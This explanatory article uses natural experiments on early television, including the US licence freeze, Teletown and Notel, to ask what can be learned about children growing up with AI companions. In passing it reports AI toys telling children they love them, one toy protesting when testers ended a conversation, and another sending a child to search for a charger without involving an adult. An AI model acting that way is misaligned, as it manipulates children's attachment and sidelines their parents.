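# What television's arrival teaches about children growing up with AI companions

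## Television, AI companions and how a natural experiment works

Children are beginning to grow up with machines that hold conversations, including phone apps, plush animals and small robots. Spichak (2026) reported in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that toymakers sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025. Parents and regulators want to know how years of this affect children's learning, talk and relationships, but nobody knows yet because the children who started early have not grown up.

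Television raised the same worry in the 1950s, and researchers do have long-run evidence about its effects. The signal reached some places years before others, for reasons that had little to do with the families who lived there. This happened in American cities between 1948 and 1954, for example. Researchers could therefore compare children who had television with similar children who did not have it yet. Economists have since used the same method to study later media, such as cable television in India and Fox News in the United States, but those studies looked at adults' attitudes, births and votes. Broadcast television is probably still the best-documented case of how a new medium in the home affects children.

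How useful that evidence is for understanding AI companions depends on how good the television studies are and how similar AI companions are to television.

### What children are talking to

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a program that converses on any subject and helps with almost any task. An AI companion is a conversational AI system built or used for an ongoing social relationship. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, gives the example of Replika, which its maker advertises as "your personal chatbot companion". Companions can be friends, but *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) also counts mentors, relatives and romantic partners.

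An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended conversations using a language model, the type of program that runs chatbots and is trained on very large amounts of text. One example is the Miko 3, a robot for ages 5 to 10. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon had removed it from its site by early December 2026. "Child-facing assistant" is the widest term. It covers any conversational AI system meant for children or known to have them among its users, including toys, companions and products like ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August 2026 for ages 13 to 17 (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026).

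The word "used" matters in the definition of a companion because marketing labels miss a good deal of what children do with AI products. For *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator and sorted products by how companies market them. On that basis, 8% had ever used a companion and 78% an assistant such as ChatGPT, yet half of the assistant users had gone to it for personal or social reasons. That half is an overcount, since it includes children who only asked about their physical health.

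Lawmakers have also had trouble defining an AI companion. The CHAT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Senate's GUARD Act would cover a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship", whatever its purpose. A child who confides in ChatGPT every night would probably count as having a companion under the GUARD Act but not under the CHAT Act.

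There is little direct evidence of how these systems affect children. *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes a review by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of more than 30 documents on children and AI. Only 5.26% dealt with how AI affects relationships and attachment, which would fit two documents out of 38. The lab reviewed policy briefs, white papers and reports, so the figure reflects what organisations chose to write about, and academic journals could hold much more.

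Spichak reported that a University of Cambridge team searched for research on AI toys and early development and found seven studies, all from 2019 to 2022, before large language models became widespread. The Congressional Research Service concluded that much of what is known about chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves.

### Why heavy and light viewers make a poor comparison

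The obvious way to study a medium, comparing children who use it a lot with children who use it a little, gives very weak evidence of cause. Families who keep the television on all day may have less money, longer working hours or less schooling than families who rarely switch it on, and each of these can hold back a child's reading, whatever the effect of television. Cause can also run backwards. A parent may put a restless toddler in front of a screen to get dinner cooked, so heavy viewers could be more restless even if television doesn't make them so.

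Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured, such as income. Following the same children for years shows whether the viewing or the restlessness came first. But, as the economists Price and Dahl argued in *Using Natural Experiments to Study the Impact of Media on the Family* (2012), people still choose how much they watch, and whatever drives that choice may also drive the outcome. AI companions raise the same problem, because a lonely teenager has more reason to download one. Loneliness among users would therefore not show that the companion caused it.

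A randomised trial avoids the problem by choosing at random who watches. No one can randomly decide how a toddler will spend the next ten years. A natural experiment, or quasi-experiment, instead uses an outside event, such as the arrival of a television signal, to compare people who got the new thing with similar people who did not.

Price and Dahl describe an unusually clean natural experiment in Indonesia, where two neighbouring villages can have very different television reception because a mountain blocks the signal to one of them. The economist Benjamin Olken calculated how much of each village's signal was due to terrain alone, after accounting for factors such as distance from the nearest city. Each extra channel was associated with 7% fewer social groups in a village and with adults attending 11% fewer group meetings. It is hard to see how a mountain could have made people less sociable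 except by affecting reception.

Chatbots rarely provide this kind of natural experiment, because a company can release an app to a whole country on one day. Temporary bans on selling many AI toys take effect in California in January 2027 and in New York in February, and they may provide one if researchers are ready to study them.

### Two towns and four numbers

Most of the television studies have no mountain blocking the signal, so they compare places that got television at different times. Suppose two towns give the same reading test to their ten-year-olds in 1949 and again in 1953. The early town gets a television signal in 1950 and the late town in 1954. The average scores here are invented.

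| | 1949 | 1953 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early town | 52 | 57 | +5 |
| Late town | 48 | 51 | +3 |

Comparing the two towns in 1953 suggests that television added 6 points (57 − 51). But the early town was 4 points ahead before anyone there owned a set. Comparing the early town with its own past suggests 5 points (57 − 52), but scores were rising in the late town as well, with no television at all. The method of difference-in-differences subtracts the late town's change from the early town's:

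(57 − 52) − (51 − 48) = 2

So the estimate is that television added 2 points. The subtraction removes any fixed gap between the towns and anything that raised scores equally in both. It assumes that without television the early town would have gained 3 points, as the late town did. If a good new school opened in the early town in 1951, the 2 points may be due to the school, and there would be no way to tell from the four numbers. Two towns are therefore weak evidence. The problem is smaller with a hundred towns, since new schools are unlikely to have opened in all the early ones and none of the late ones.

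A researcher with only one round of tests can use age groups as the columns instead of years. In the early town, the younger pupils had television before they started school and the older pupils did not. The late town shows how much younger and older pupils differ for other reasons.

The 2 points are also the effect of the signal's arrival averaged over all children in the early town, including those whose families didn't buy a set. If half the families bought one and the other children were unaffected, the effect on children with a set at home was 4 points.

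Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary, which researchers measure with the standard deviation (SD). On a test with the usual bell-shaped spread, about two thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average. If the SD of the invented test is 10 points, television added 0.2 SD, which would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. A gain of 0.02 SD would move the same pupil up by less than one percentile point. No parent or teacher would notice that, and a simple comparison would need roughly 40,000 pupils in each group to detect it reliably.

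No statistical test can prove that the assumption behind a natural experiment holds, because it concerns something nobody observed. Researchers have to support it indirectly. Price and Dahl describe how Robert Jensen and Emily Oster did this for 180 Indian villages, 21 of which got cable television during a three-year study. Cable might have gone to villages that were already modernising, so Jensen and Oster checked that attitudes in the 21 villages had not been changing differently beforehand than in the others, and that getting cable next year did not predict attitudes this year. They also found that cable operators chose villages mostly by the cost of supplying them.

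Even a sound natural experiment measures the effect of television together with the effect of losing whatever it replaced. This loss of time for other activities is called displacement, and it can reverse a result. In the laboratory, people behave more aggressively straight after a violent film clip than after a peaceful one. Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna studied weekends when American cinemas happened to be showing a violent blockbuster. For every million people who went to see one, violent crime fell by a little over 1% that evening, and it fell further later in the night. Their explanation was that some of the people most likely to commit violence were in a cinema when they might otherwise have been drinking in a bar. Both results can be right, because the laboratory studies compare a violent film with a peaceful one, while the cinema study compares a violent film with whatever people would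 otherwise have done that evening.

The same reasoning applies to children at home. An hour in front of a screen may replace an hour of being read to for one child and an hour of boredom for another, so the same programme could set the first child back and help the second.

### Bonds and replies

People worry about how AI companions affect children's relationships as well as their test scores. Psychologists distinguish attachment from parasocial relationships. Attachment is a child's lasting bond with a caregiver whom the child seeks for comfort and uses as a base for exploring. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the person, such as a four-year-old's devotion to a cartoon character. Children have formed such bonds with television characters for decades.

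A contingent reply is a response whose timing and content depend on what the child has just done or said. For example, a parent answers when a baby babbles, or names a dog when a toddler points at it. Shah and Murphy-Reuter call such exchanges "serve and return", a phrase from Harvard's Center on the Developing Child, and describe them as a critical engine of development.

A machine that responds to what a child says fits neither of the two kinds of bond. The relationship is not one-sided like a child's bond with a cartoon character, but there is no person for the child to get to know. Shah and Murphy-Reuter draw on the surgeon Dana Suskind's argument that friction with other people is useful to children because they have to cope with someone else's needs and make amends after hurting them, whereas a chatbot has no hurt feelings to repair. The argument is plausible but not yet established.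 Shah and Murphy-Reuter add that researchers still lack evidence on how children interpret exchanges with chatbots or compare them with human ones.

### Where a conversation differs from a broadcast

Price and Dahl warn that the results of a natural experiment may not hold outside its own time and place. Applying results from television to AI also means applying them to a different technology, and any one of five properties of conversational systems could make the comparison invalid.

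The most obvious difference between television and an AI companion is that the companion replies to the child. A television presenter can ask a question and pause, but the pause is the same length whatever the child says. If talk is useful to young children because the replies depend on what they say, television studies will understate what an AI companion can teach. They may also understate how strongly children bond with it, for the same reason.

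An AI companion also remembers the child. AI toys may tell children that they "love" them, recall past conversations and ask about their day, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). For the teenage users of companion chatbots in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), stored memory gave the relationship "a shared past" and affected whether they saw the companion as the same entity from one day to the next. Television characters had no shared past with an individual child, so the older research offers no comparison.

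An AI toy also adapts to the child using it. Every child in a town that got television early could watch the same few channels, so "exposure to television" meant roughly the same thing for all of them. Two children with identical toys may have conversations with almost nothing in common, and an average effect across them could describe neither child. Researchers could look up what 1950s children saw in a newspaper's television schedule, but to know what a toy told a child they need the recordings, which the manufacturer usually controls.

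A child can use an AI companion alone. Children watched television alone too, but most households had one set, in a shared room where a parent could hear it. In a commentary, Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe children of five and six playing with an AI plush toy they had named Gremmy. When its battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house. It never suggested asking an adult. Shah and Murphy-Reuter acknowledge that this is one family's experience, but it illustrates how an adult can be left out of the exchange more easily than with a television in the living room.

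Finally, the company can change the product after sale. FoloToy altered its AI bear Kumma after an internal safety audit, The National (2025) reported. When the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund retested the Miko 3 in 2026, the toy was less likely than before to protest when testers ended a conversation, according to Giella. OpenAI moves any user it identifies as under 18 to the teen version of ChatGPT, where the chatbot is blocked from implying that it has feelings for the user. These changes may be improvements, but each one makes earlier studies out of date, and a child who gets a toy at four may have used many versions of it by the time they sit an exam at fourteen. The changes can also affect children directly. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* saw changes to the platform as changes to a relationship they valued. Broadcasters have also cancelled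 programmes that children loved, but every viewer lost the same programme on the same day.

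## Television's arrival in American cities, 1948–1954

The US government stopped licensing new television stations from September 1948 until 1952. Cities that already had a station kept it, and most others had to wait. During those years a three-year-old in Albany could have television at home and a three-year-old in Denver could not, whatever their parents wanted. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2008) used differences in when cities got television to estimate how watching it before school age affected test scores in adolescence. They found that extra years of early television had, if anything, a small positive effect on the average pupil, and that children from the least advantaged homes probably gained the most.

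### The licence freeze

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, approved commercial television in July 1941. A wartime ban on building stations then slowed its growth, and Americans had fewer than 20,000 sets in use during the war. Between 1946 and 1948 the FCC issued over 100 new licences.

Television stations on the same channel interfere with each other if they are too close together. According to the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952), evidence at a 1948 hearing raised serious doubts about the technical basis of the agency's table of channels. On 30 September 1948 the FCC announced that it would not act on applications for new stations while it revised the rules. Officials expected this freeze to last a few months, according to *TV Thaw*, a Time report from the week it ended. It lasted three and a half years, and half the country still had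 no television at the end. The United States then had 108 stations, and the new table made room for 2,053.

The freeze is useful to researchers because radio interference caused it, and radio interference has nothing to do with how children do at school. But cities did not get television in random order. According to the FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953), officials handling applications after the freeze started with the largest cities among those at least 40 miles from a working station. Station owners also preferred places where people had money to spend, since advertisers paid for the programmes. Markets that got television before 1952 had on average five times the population of later ones and 24% higher income per head.

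Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore adjusted for population and income throughout. After that adjustment, the timing of television's arrival no longer had a statistically significant relationship with a market's schooling, age or racial make-up. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), an earlier draft of the paper, lists the markets that got television sooner than their size and wealth would predict, such as Erie, Toledo and Omaha, and those that got it later, such as Denver, Portland and Tampa. The cities in each group have no obvious trait in common.

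### Pupils who sat tests in 1965

The test scores come from the Coleman Study, a federal survey that tested 567,148 American pupils in five grades in the autumn of 1965. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the scores of the 346,562 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12, who were about 11, 14 and 17 years old. All took tests in mathematics, spatial reasoning, vocabulary and reading, and the two older grades also took a general knowledge test.

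The survey also asked pupils how many hours of television they currently watched, so the two economists could make the usual comparison of heavy and light viewers. When the 2006 draft adjusted for family background, including race, parents' education and the language spoken at home, each extra daily hour of television was associated with an average score 0.010 SD higher. When it adjusted instead for possessions that indicate wealth, such as a telephone, a refrigerator or a car, each extra hour was associated with a score 0.028 SD lower. Chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

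The sign changed because each version left out a different factor. Children of educated parents watched less and scored better, so ignoring education makes television look harmful. Children in wealthier homes watched more, perhaps because their families had better sets, and also scored better, so ignoring wealth makes television look helpful. Gentzkow and Shapiro called drawing causal conclusions from such correlations "a dubious enterprise". They also reported that wealthier households seemed to watch less in more recent data, so in newer studies either omission would make television look harmful.

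### The two-city comparison

Their alternative was difference-in-differences, with age groups in place of years. They illustrate it with two cities, one that got television in 1948 and one that got it in 1954, and suppose for the sake of argument that early television lowers test scores. In the first city, every pupil could have watched from birth. In the second, the sixth-graders had television from birth, the ninth-graders from age three and the twelfth-graders from age six. The twelfth-graders in the second city should then do well compared with the younger pupils there, because they lived longest without television. The first city should show no such pattern, so its differences between grades can be subtracted from the second city's.

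| Grade in 1965 | Typical year of birth | Years when aged 2–6 | Age when television reached the 1954 city | Average years with a set at home, ages 2–6, all markets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1954 | 1956–60 | From birth | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1951 | 1953–57 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 1948 | 1950–54 | 6 | 1.8 |

Families bought sets soon after a station opened, as the comparison requires. In 1950, between 8% and 35% of households owned one in markets where broadcasting had begun before that year, compared with no more than about 1% in markets where it had not. By 1960 the gap had nearly closed. The date of the first broadcast therefore made a large difference to the preschool years of a child born in 1948 but almost none to those of a child born in 1954.

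### From signal dates to years of exposure

A city with a signal was not a city where every child had television, and the survey did not ask when each family bought its first set. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated exposure from the share of households in each county that owned a set each year, which they took from the 1950 and 1960 censuses and from trade publications. They filled in missing years with an S-shaped curve. Then they added up the shares for the five years in which a group of pupils was aged two to six. In their example, 10% of households in a county had a set when the twelfth-graders were two, 11% when they were three, and so on up to 14% at six:

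0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.60

Those pupils had an expected exposure of 0.6 years. This averages over a county where most children had no set and a few had one for all five years. It counts years with a set in the house, regardless of what or how much the child watched. A small 1958 survey in San Francisco found that three-year-olds watched 0.7 hours of television on a weekday and five-year-olds 2.3 hours.

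The equation that links exposure to test scores is

y_gc = β·TV_gc + γ_g·W_c + δ_c + μ_g + ε_gc

- y_gc is the average test score of pupils in grade g in place c, where a place is a metropolitan area or a county.
- TV_gc is their expected years of television between ages two and six.
- β is the number the authors wanted, the effect on scores of one more year of television.
- W_c is the population and income of the television market, and γ_g lets these matter differently in each grade.
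- δ_c absorbs anything about a place that affects all its grades equally, such as rich parents or good schools.
- μ_g absorbs anything about a grade that is the same everywhere.
- ε_gc is everything else.

For the main estimates, they used data on individual pupils, replaced δ_c with a separate term for each school, and adjusted for each pupil's family background.

TV_gc still depends partly on how keen families were to buy a set, and counties with many eager buyers may also have had many ambitious parents. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore used the date of first broadcast as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects test scores only by changing exposure. They sorted markets into early (television by 1948), middle (1949 to 1951) and late (1952 or after). They predicted each grade's exposure from its market's group, then estimated how scores changed with predicted exposure. Because the prediction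 varies only with the date, differences in families' eagerness to buy no longer affect the estimate.

Dividing their score differences by their exposure differences shows roughly how this works. Each row below gives the difference between a group of pupils and pupils in the same grade in early markets, minus the corresponding difference among sixth-graders.

| Pupils | Fewer years of television | Difference in average score | Implied gain per year of television |
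| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late markets, grade 12 | 1.09 | −0.014 SD | 0.013 SD |
| Late markets, grade 9 | 0.76 | −0.008 SD | 0.010 SD |
| Middle markets, grade 12 | 0.71 | −0.035 SD | 0.049 SD |
| Middle markets, grade 9 | 0.26 | −0.008 SD | 0.029 SD |

Pupils who had less early television scored slightly lower in all four rows, though none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. If early television had done harm, these pupils would have scored higher. In a formal test, the four comparisons disagreed no more than they would by chance.

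### The effect on the average pupil

Combining these comparisons, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that one extra preschool year of television raised the average score by about 0.02 SD. The table also shows a 95% range, calculated from their standard errors, and the effect in percentile points for a pupil in the middle of the distribution.

| Test | Effect per year (SD) | 95% range (SD) | Change in percentile points |
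| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of four tests | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.08 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −0.018 | −0.09 to +0.06 | −0.7 |
| Spatial reasoning | +0.003 | −0.07 to +0.08 | +0.1 |
| Vocabulary | +0.03 | −0.03 to +0.09 | +1.2 |
| Reading | +0.06 | just below 0 to +0.11 | +2.2 |
| General knowledge | +0.07 | −0.01 to +0.15 | +2.7 |

The reading result has a p-value of 0.065, meaning that if television had no effect on reading, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 6.5% of the time. That is weak evidence, especially since reading was one of five tests. The pattern is believable, since laboratory studies had already shown that children aged three and five can learn words from television, but the researchers said they were reluctant to draw firm conclusions from differences between academic subjects.

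The upper limit on harm is more informative. The results rule out a drop in average scores of more than about 0.03 SD, or 1.3 percentile points, per year of exposure. The estimate is not more precise, despite the sample of 346,562 pupils, because all the children in a market got television on the same date. Precision therefore depends mostly on the number of markets, which was 136. The dates also changed exposure by only about a year, even between the groups furthest apart.

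The 0.03 figure is also per year, and many children now have screens at home throughout the preschool years. If the effect simply adds up, five years of television would bring a gain of about 0.11 SD, and the largest harm that Gentzkow and Shapiro could not exclude would be about 0.16 SD. A loss of that size would matter, since it would move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 44th percentile. But this extrapolation goes well beyond the data, because no comparison in the study was close to five years of television against none.

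### Two preschool programmes as a yardstick

To judge whether 0.03 SD is small, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared it with the results of two experiments that randomly assigned poor children to preschool programmes and tested them as teenagers. The Perry programme gave children two years of part-day preschool at ages three and four. At 14 they scored about half an SD higher than the control group, enough to move an average pupil to the 69th percentile. The Abecedarian project gave children five years of full-day care and raised their scores at 15 by about a third of an SD. Per year of preschool, the gains were 0.25 SD for Perry and 0.07 to 0.08 SD for Abecedarian. If each year of television had lowered scores by as much as a year of either programme raised them, the study would very probably have detected it.

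The comparison is less reassuring per hour. The paper assumes that preschoolers watched for 1.5 hours a day, so the largest harm it could not exclude is 0.02 SD per year for each daily hour. On the same basis, it puts the Abecedarian programme's gain at only about 0.01 SD, since children spent all day there, and Perry's at 0.22 SD. Both programmes were also unusually successful. Emily Oster, the economist who studied cable television in India, writes on her website ParentData that preschool programmes tend to have smaller effects on later test scores, or none.

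### Who gained

An average effect close to zero can result from gains for some children and losses for others. Gentzkow and Shapiro had no firm reason to expect a particular pattern. Educated parents might choose better programmes, in which case their children would gain more from television. But they also read and talked to their children more, so their children had more to lose when television took up that time.

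The estimates supported the second possibility. A year of television raised average scores by 0.04 SD for children whose mothers had not finished high school and by 0.01 SD for those whose mothers had. The effect was 0.08 SD in homes where English was not the main language and 0.02 SD in other homes. It was 0.05 SD for non-white pupils and close to zero for white pupils. These estimates are noisy, and most of the gaps, taken individually, could be due to chance.

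So the authors combined the characteristics into one measure. The survey had asked pupils how often someone read to them at home before they started school, with answers from "never" to "regularly". They did not use each pupil's own answer, partly because a television in the house might itself have changed how much parents read. (When the survey checked pupils' answers against their parents', only 60 to 80% agreed.) They used the answer that a pupil's background would predict. Writing r for this index, they estimated

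effect of one year of television = β₂ + β₁·r

where r is zero for an average family and rises by one for each SD of predicted reading. They found β₂ = 0.017 and β₁ = −0.037, and the second number has a p-value of 0.021. On these figures the effect of television falls to zero for families about half an SD above the average on the index and is negative beyond that.

For children at the 10th percentile of the index, a year of television raised average scores by about 0.09 SD, or 3.5 percentile points (p = 0.061), slightly more than the Abecedarian programme achieved per year. For children at the 90th percentile, whose parents probably read to them most, the estimate was a loss of 0.026 SD. This is not statistically different from zero, but the range around it runs from a loss of about 0.09 SD to a gain of about 0.04. The finding that television did no more than 0.03 SD of harm per year therefore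 applies to the average pupil, and the harm could have been much larger for children who were read to often.

There is one sign that some children lost out. White pupils scored 0.09 SD lower in general knowledge for each year of early television, a statistically significant result. The 2006 draft states this plainly, while the later version gives the same number in a table but does not discuss it in the text. The study tested many combinations of group and subject, so one such result could be a fluke, but it also fits the study's account of who should gain and lose.

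### What television replaced

Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation was that television's effect depends on the educational value of the activities it replaces. Surveys at the time found that children with television at home played, slept and read less than other children. By the same reasoning, whether an AI toy set a child back would depend partly on whether it replaced a grandparent's stories or time alone.

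The study has no data on what individual children gave up, so the evidence for this account is indirect. Another possible explanation is that children in some homes watched more television. Families with less educated mothers were somewhat slower to buy a set, but their children watched slightly more once they had one. Adjusting for both differences left the results nearly unchanged. Television may also have taught English to children who heard little of it. This probably explains some of the gain, but the advantage for children with a low reading index was about as large in mathematics and spatial reasoning as in vocabulary, where English lessons would matter most.

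A harder objection is that the result by family background needs a stronger assumption than the average result does. It assumes that, apart from television's effect, the gap between younger and older pupils from disadvantaged families was the same in early and late markets. If schools for poor or black children were improving faster in one set of markets, the estimates of television's effect on these children would be too high or too low. The adjustments for population and income would only partly correct for this.

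### Testing the assumptions

The average result rests on a similar assumption about all pupils together. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for trouble in several places.

The first concern was that cohorts might differ for reasons other than television. If the younger pupils in late markets happened to have better-educated parents than the older ones, the method would mistake this for an effect of television. The study tested whether 12 family characteristics, most of them strong predictors of test scores, were related to the exposure that the broadcast dates predicted. None was significantly related on its own, and the joint test gave p = 0.17. Similar tests on teachers and on trends in school quality gave p-values of 0.11 and 0.10. All three values are above the conventional 0.05 threshold, though not by a wide margin, and the study reports that the differences that do exist have no consistent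 direction.

Children who moved are a second source of error, because the study assigned each pupil the television history of the place where he or she lived in 1965. About 72% of pupils had spent most of their lives in the same locality and another 13% elsewhere in the same state. If the gains are real, they should be clearer among pupils who stayed, because the assigned history is more accurate for them. The 2006 draft reports +0.023 SD per year for pupils who had grown up in the state and −0.012 for those who had grown up elsewhere. The difference is in the expected direction, but the second group had only about 51,000 pupils and its estimate is too imprecise to prove much.

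School dropout could also create a false gain in test scores. If early television led weak pupils to leave school before grade 12, the twelfth-graders who remained would have higher average scores. Using census records, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a year of early television changed the chance of finishing high school by about 0.2 of a percentage point, which is statistically no different from zero. They also found no sign of harm to test scores when they left out the twelfth-graders. The census figures on adult pay are much less conclusive. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each year of early television lowered earnings by 4%, but they could rule out only losses greater than about 11%.

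None of these checks tests the assumption that television's arrival affected scores only through the set in the child's home. Television also changed local life in other ways. Woojin Kim, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Television gets you to spend money* (2022), used the same freeze and found that retail sales grew 3 to 4% more in counties with television than in those without, with cars making up a third of the difference. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025) describes a study by George Fenton and Felix Koenig, who found that television's arrival affected the work decisions of people close to retirement. The 0.02 SD is best read as the effect of television together with whatever else it changed in a family, including what parents bought and how they spent their time.

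### What the scores leave out

Programmes in the 1950s differed from later ones. Small children watched puppet shows such as *Howdy Doody* and much of what their parents watched, and primary-school pupils named *I Love Lucy* their favourite programme three years running. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that the popular shows of 2003, such as *The Simpsons*, do not look obviously less demanding, but this is only a judgement about titles. Later roll-outs of commercial and digital channels in Europe had different results.

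The study also measured pupils between five and eleven years after their preschool years ended, so it would miss a delay in talking at age three that a child had made up by eleven. The authors say that for violence and obesity, immediate effects may matter more than distant ones. They left out children under two because they lacked information about viewing at those ages, and the test-score results do not cover television's effect on children already at school.

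The data on behaviour come from only a few questions that pupils answered in 1965. Early television had no clear effect on homework, membership of clubs and teams, or how far pupils wanted to go in school. Each year of exposure was associated with a 0.08 SD drop in the number of books pupils read over the summer, and the statistical evidence for that loss is about as strong as the evidence for the gain in reading scores.

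The Coleman Study recorded whether pupils lived with their parents, but not how close they were to them or whom they went to for comfort. Much of the worry about AI companions concerns attachment, and a child's test scores at 14 give almost no information about it.

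## Canadian towns before and after television

Gentzkow and Shapiro explained their results by what television replaced, but they had no record of what any child gave up to watch it. Researchers who reached Canadian towns while some still had no television could ask about this. They also measured things that school tests don't cover, such as playground fighting and how often families went out. Their samples were tiny compared with the Coleman Study's, and popular writers have claimed much more for the best-known of these studies than its data support.

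### Where the hundred minutes came from

Schramm, Lyle and Parker (1961), in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, could not find two similar American towns, one with television and one without. Even in towns where only a fifth of homes had television, more than three-quarters of the children watched it regularly, either at a friend's house or as a snowy picture from a signal leaking out of someone else's cable. Researchers who hope to learn from a ban on AI toys should expect children under the ban to encounter the toys in similar ways.

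So the three authors went to western Canada. In 1959 they compared two communities of about 5,000 people each, which they called Teletown and Radiotown. The two had similar industries and schools, but Radiotown was 200 miles from the nearest station that broadcast over the air. First-graders in Teletown, aged five or six, watched for about 100 minutes a day. Compared with first-graders in Radiotown, they spent less time on the following:

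| Activity | Fewer minutes a day in Teletown |
| --- | --- |
| Radio | 35 |
| Play | 33 |
| Sleep (later bedtime) | 13 |
| Films and comic books | about 20 |
| Total | 101 |

The total matches the 100 minutes of viewing almost exactly, which is partly luck. The 20 minutes is a rough conversion from counts of films and comics, and the book gives the gap in comics as about two and a half a week in one paragraph but four a month in the next. Children also do two things at once, so according to the book, the hours in a child's day often add up to more than 24. Still, the broad split is probably right, with a little over half the time coming from other entertainment and the rest from play and sleep.

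Book reading did not fall, at least among older children. Sixth- and tenth-graders read 2.9 books a month in Teletown and 3.1 in Radiotown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those in Teletown did about 15 minutes less homework and read fewer comics and pulp magazines. Schramm and his co-authors concluded that television mainly displaced whatever had met the same needs less well, such as radio drama and adventure stories. If that rule holds for AI companions, they will first displace children's current sources of company and conversation, which for many children are other people.

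Teletown's two cinemas had also closed by the time of the study, and townspeople blamed television. Even children whose parents never bought a set could no longer go to the cinema in town.

Schramm and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison by the child psychologist Eleanor Maccoby, who interviewed 332 mothers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the winter of 1950–51, soon after television came to the Boston area. Children with a set at home went to bed about 25 minutes later on weekdays and had about an hour and a half less active play. Among teenagers she matched by age, sex and social class, 54% of those with television did no homework on a weekday, against 43% of those without.

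Children in Cambridge lost nearly three times as much play as children in Teletown. Novelty may explain some of the difference, because children watched about an hour longer in the first weeks after a set arrived than later. Maccoby also compared families who had chosen to buy a set early with neighbours who had not, and matching on social class would not remove every difference between them. Teletown had television and Radiotown did not because of their distance from a transmitter, not family choice, but the researchers studied each town only once, so any difference that existed before television would look like an effect of it.

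### Notel, Unitel and Multitel

A stronger design includes measurements from before the signal arrives. In 1973 psychologists at the University of British Columbia, led by Tannis MacBeth Williams, learned that a town with no television reception was about to get it. They called the town Notel and compared it with two similar towns: Unitel, which received only the Canadian public broadcaster CBC, and Multitel, which received CBC and the three big American networks. The team tested and observed children in all three towns before Notel got CBC and again two years after.

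The study uses difference-in-differences to compare Notel, which gained television, with two towns that already had it. The method assumes that television's effects on children in those two towns had levelled off by 1973. If the effects were still growing, the comparison would understate television's effect in Notel.

Students on the project wrote theses on parts of it, and Williams edited a book, *The Impact of Television*, published in 1986. The theses are the better guide to the test results because they include the null results.

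### One idea test out of two

Linda Harrison gave four tests to children in grades 4 and 7, who were about 9 and 12. Vocabulary and Block Design, in which a child copies a pattern with coloured blocks, came from a standard intelligence scale. The other two measured how many ideas a child could produce. In Alternate Uses, a child names different uses for an everyday object, and in Pattern Meanings, a child suggests what an abstract drawing could be.

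*The relationship of television viewing to creativity and intelligence* (Harrison, 1974) reported the first round, with 160 children. Those without television produced more ideas in response to verbal prompts, but responses to drawings showed no clear pattern. Children who watched more television had larger vocabularies.

*The relationship between television viewing and school children's performance* (Harrison, 1977) added a second round two years and four months after the first, bringing the total to 443 children. The vocabulary advantage of television disappeared. Television also had no relationship with Block Design or Pattern Meanings, and it had a negative effect on Alternate Uses. Williams told the Los Angeles Times (*Surprising Findings on Kids and TV*, 1988) that Notel's children had started ahead of the others at generating ideas but had fallen to the same level two years after television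 came.

The result is suggestive but not strong. If television affected none of the four abilities and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one result would cross the usual 5% threshold. Notel's early lead and later fall are also not separate pieces of evidence, because both depend on the same first-round scores. That round included only about 27 children per grade in each town. If the Notel group had scored high by luck, its lead would have shrunk on a second test with or without television.

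Williams also reported that adults in the town without television solved creative problems faster than adults elsewhere, and kept trying for longer when they failed. This evidence comes from different people, so it helps a little. But we would see the same result if Notel's residents were simply more patient and inventive, and their children took after them.

### The playground

For *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (Joy, 1978), observers coded physical and verbal aggression in the school grounds among 120 children in 1973 and 120 in 1975. Aggression rose significantly in Notel and did not change significantly in Unitel or Multitel. Ratings by teachers and classmates were broadly consistent with the observations, and the rise was not limited to children who were already aggressive.

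*The Effects of Media Violence on Children* (Ledingham, Ledingham and Richardson, 1993), a review for the Canadian health ministry, reports that the team followed 45 children from grades 1 and 2 over the two years. Verbal and physical aggression rose only among those in Notel. The researchers found almost the same result when they compared the 1973 children with different children in the same grades in 1975.

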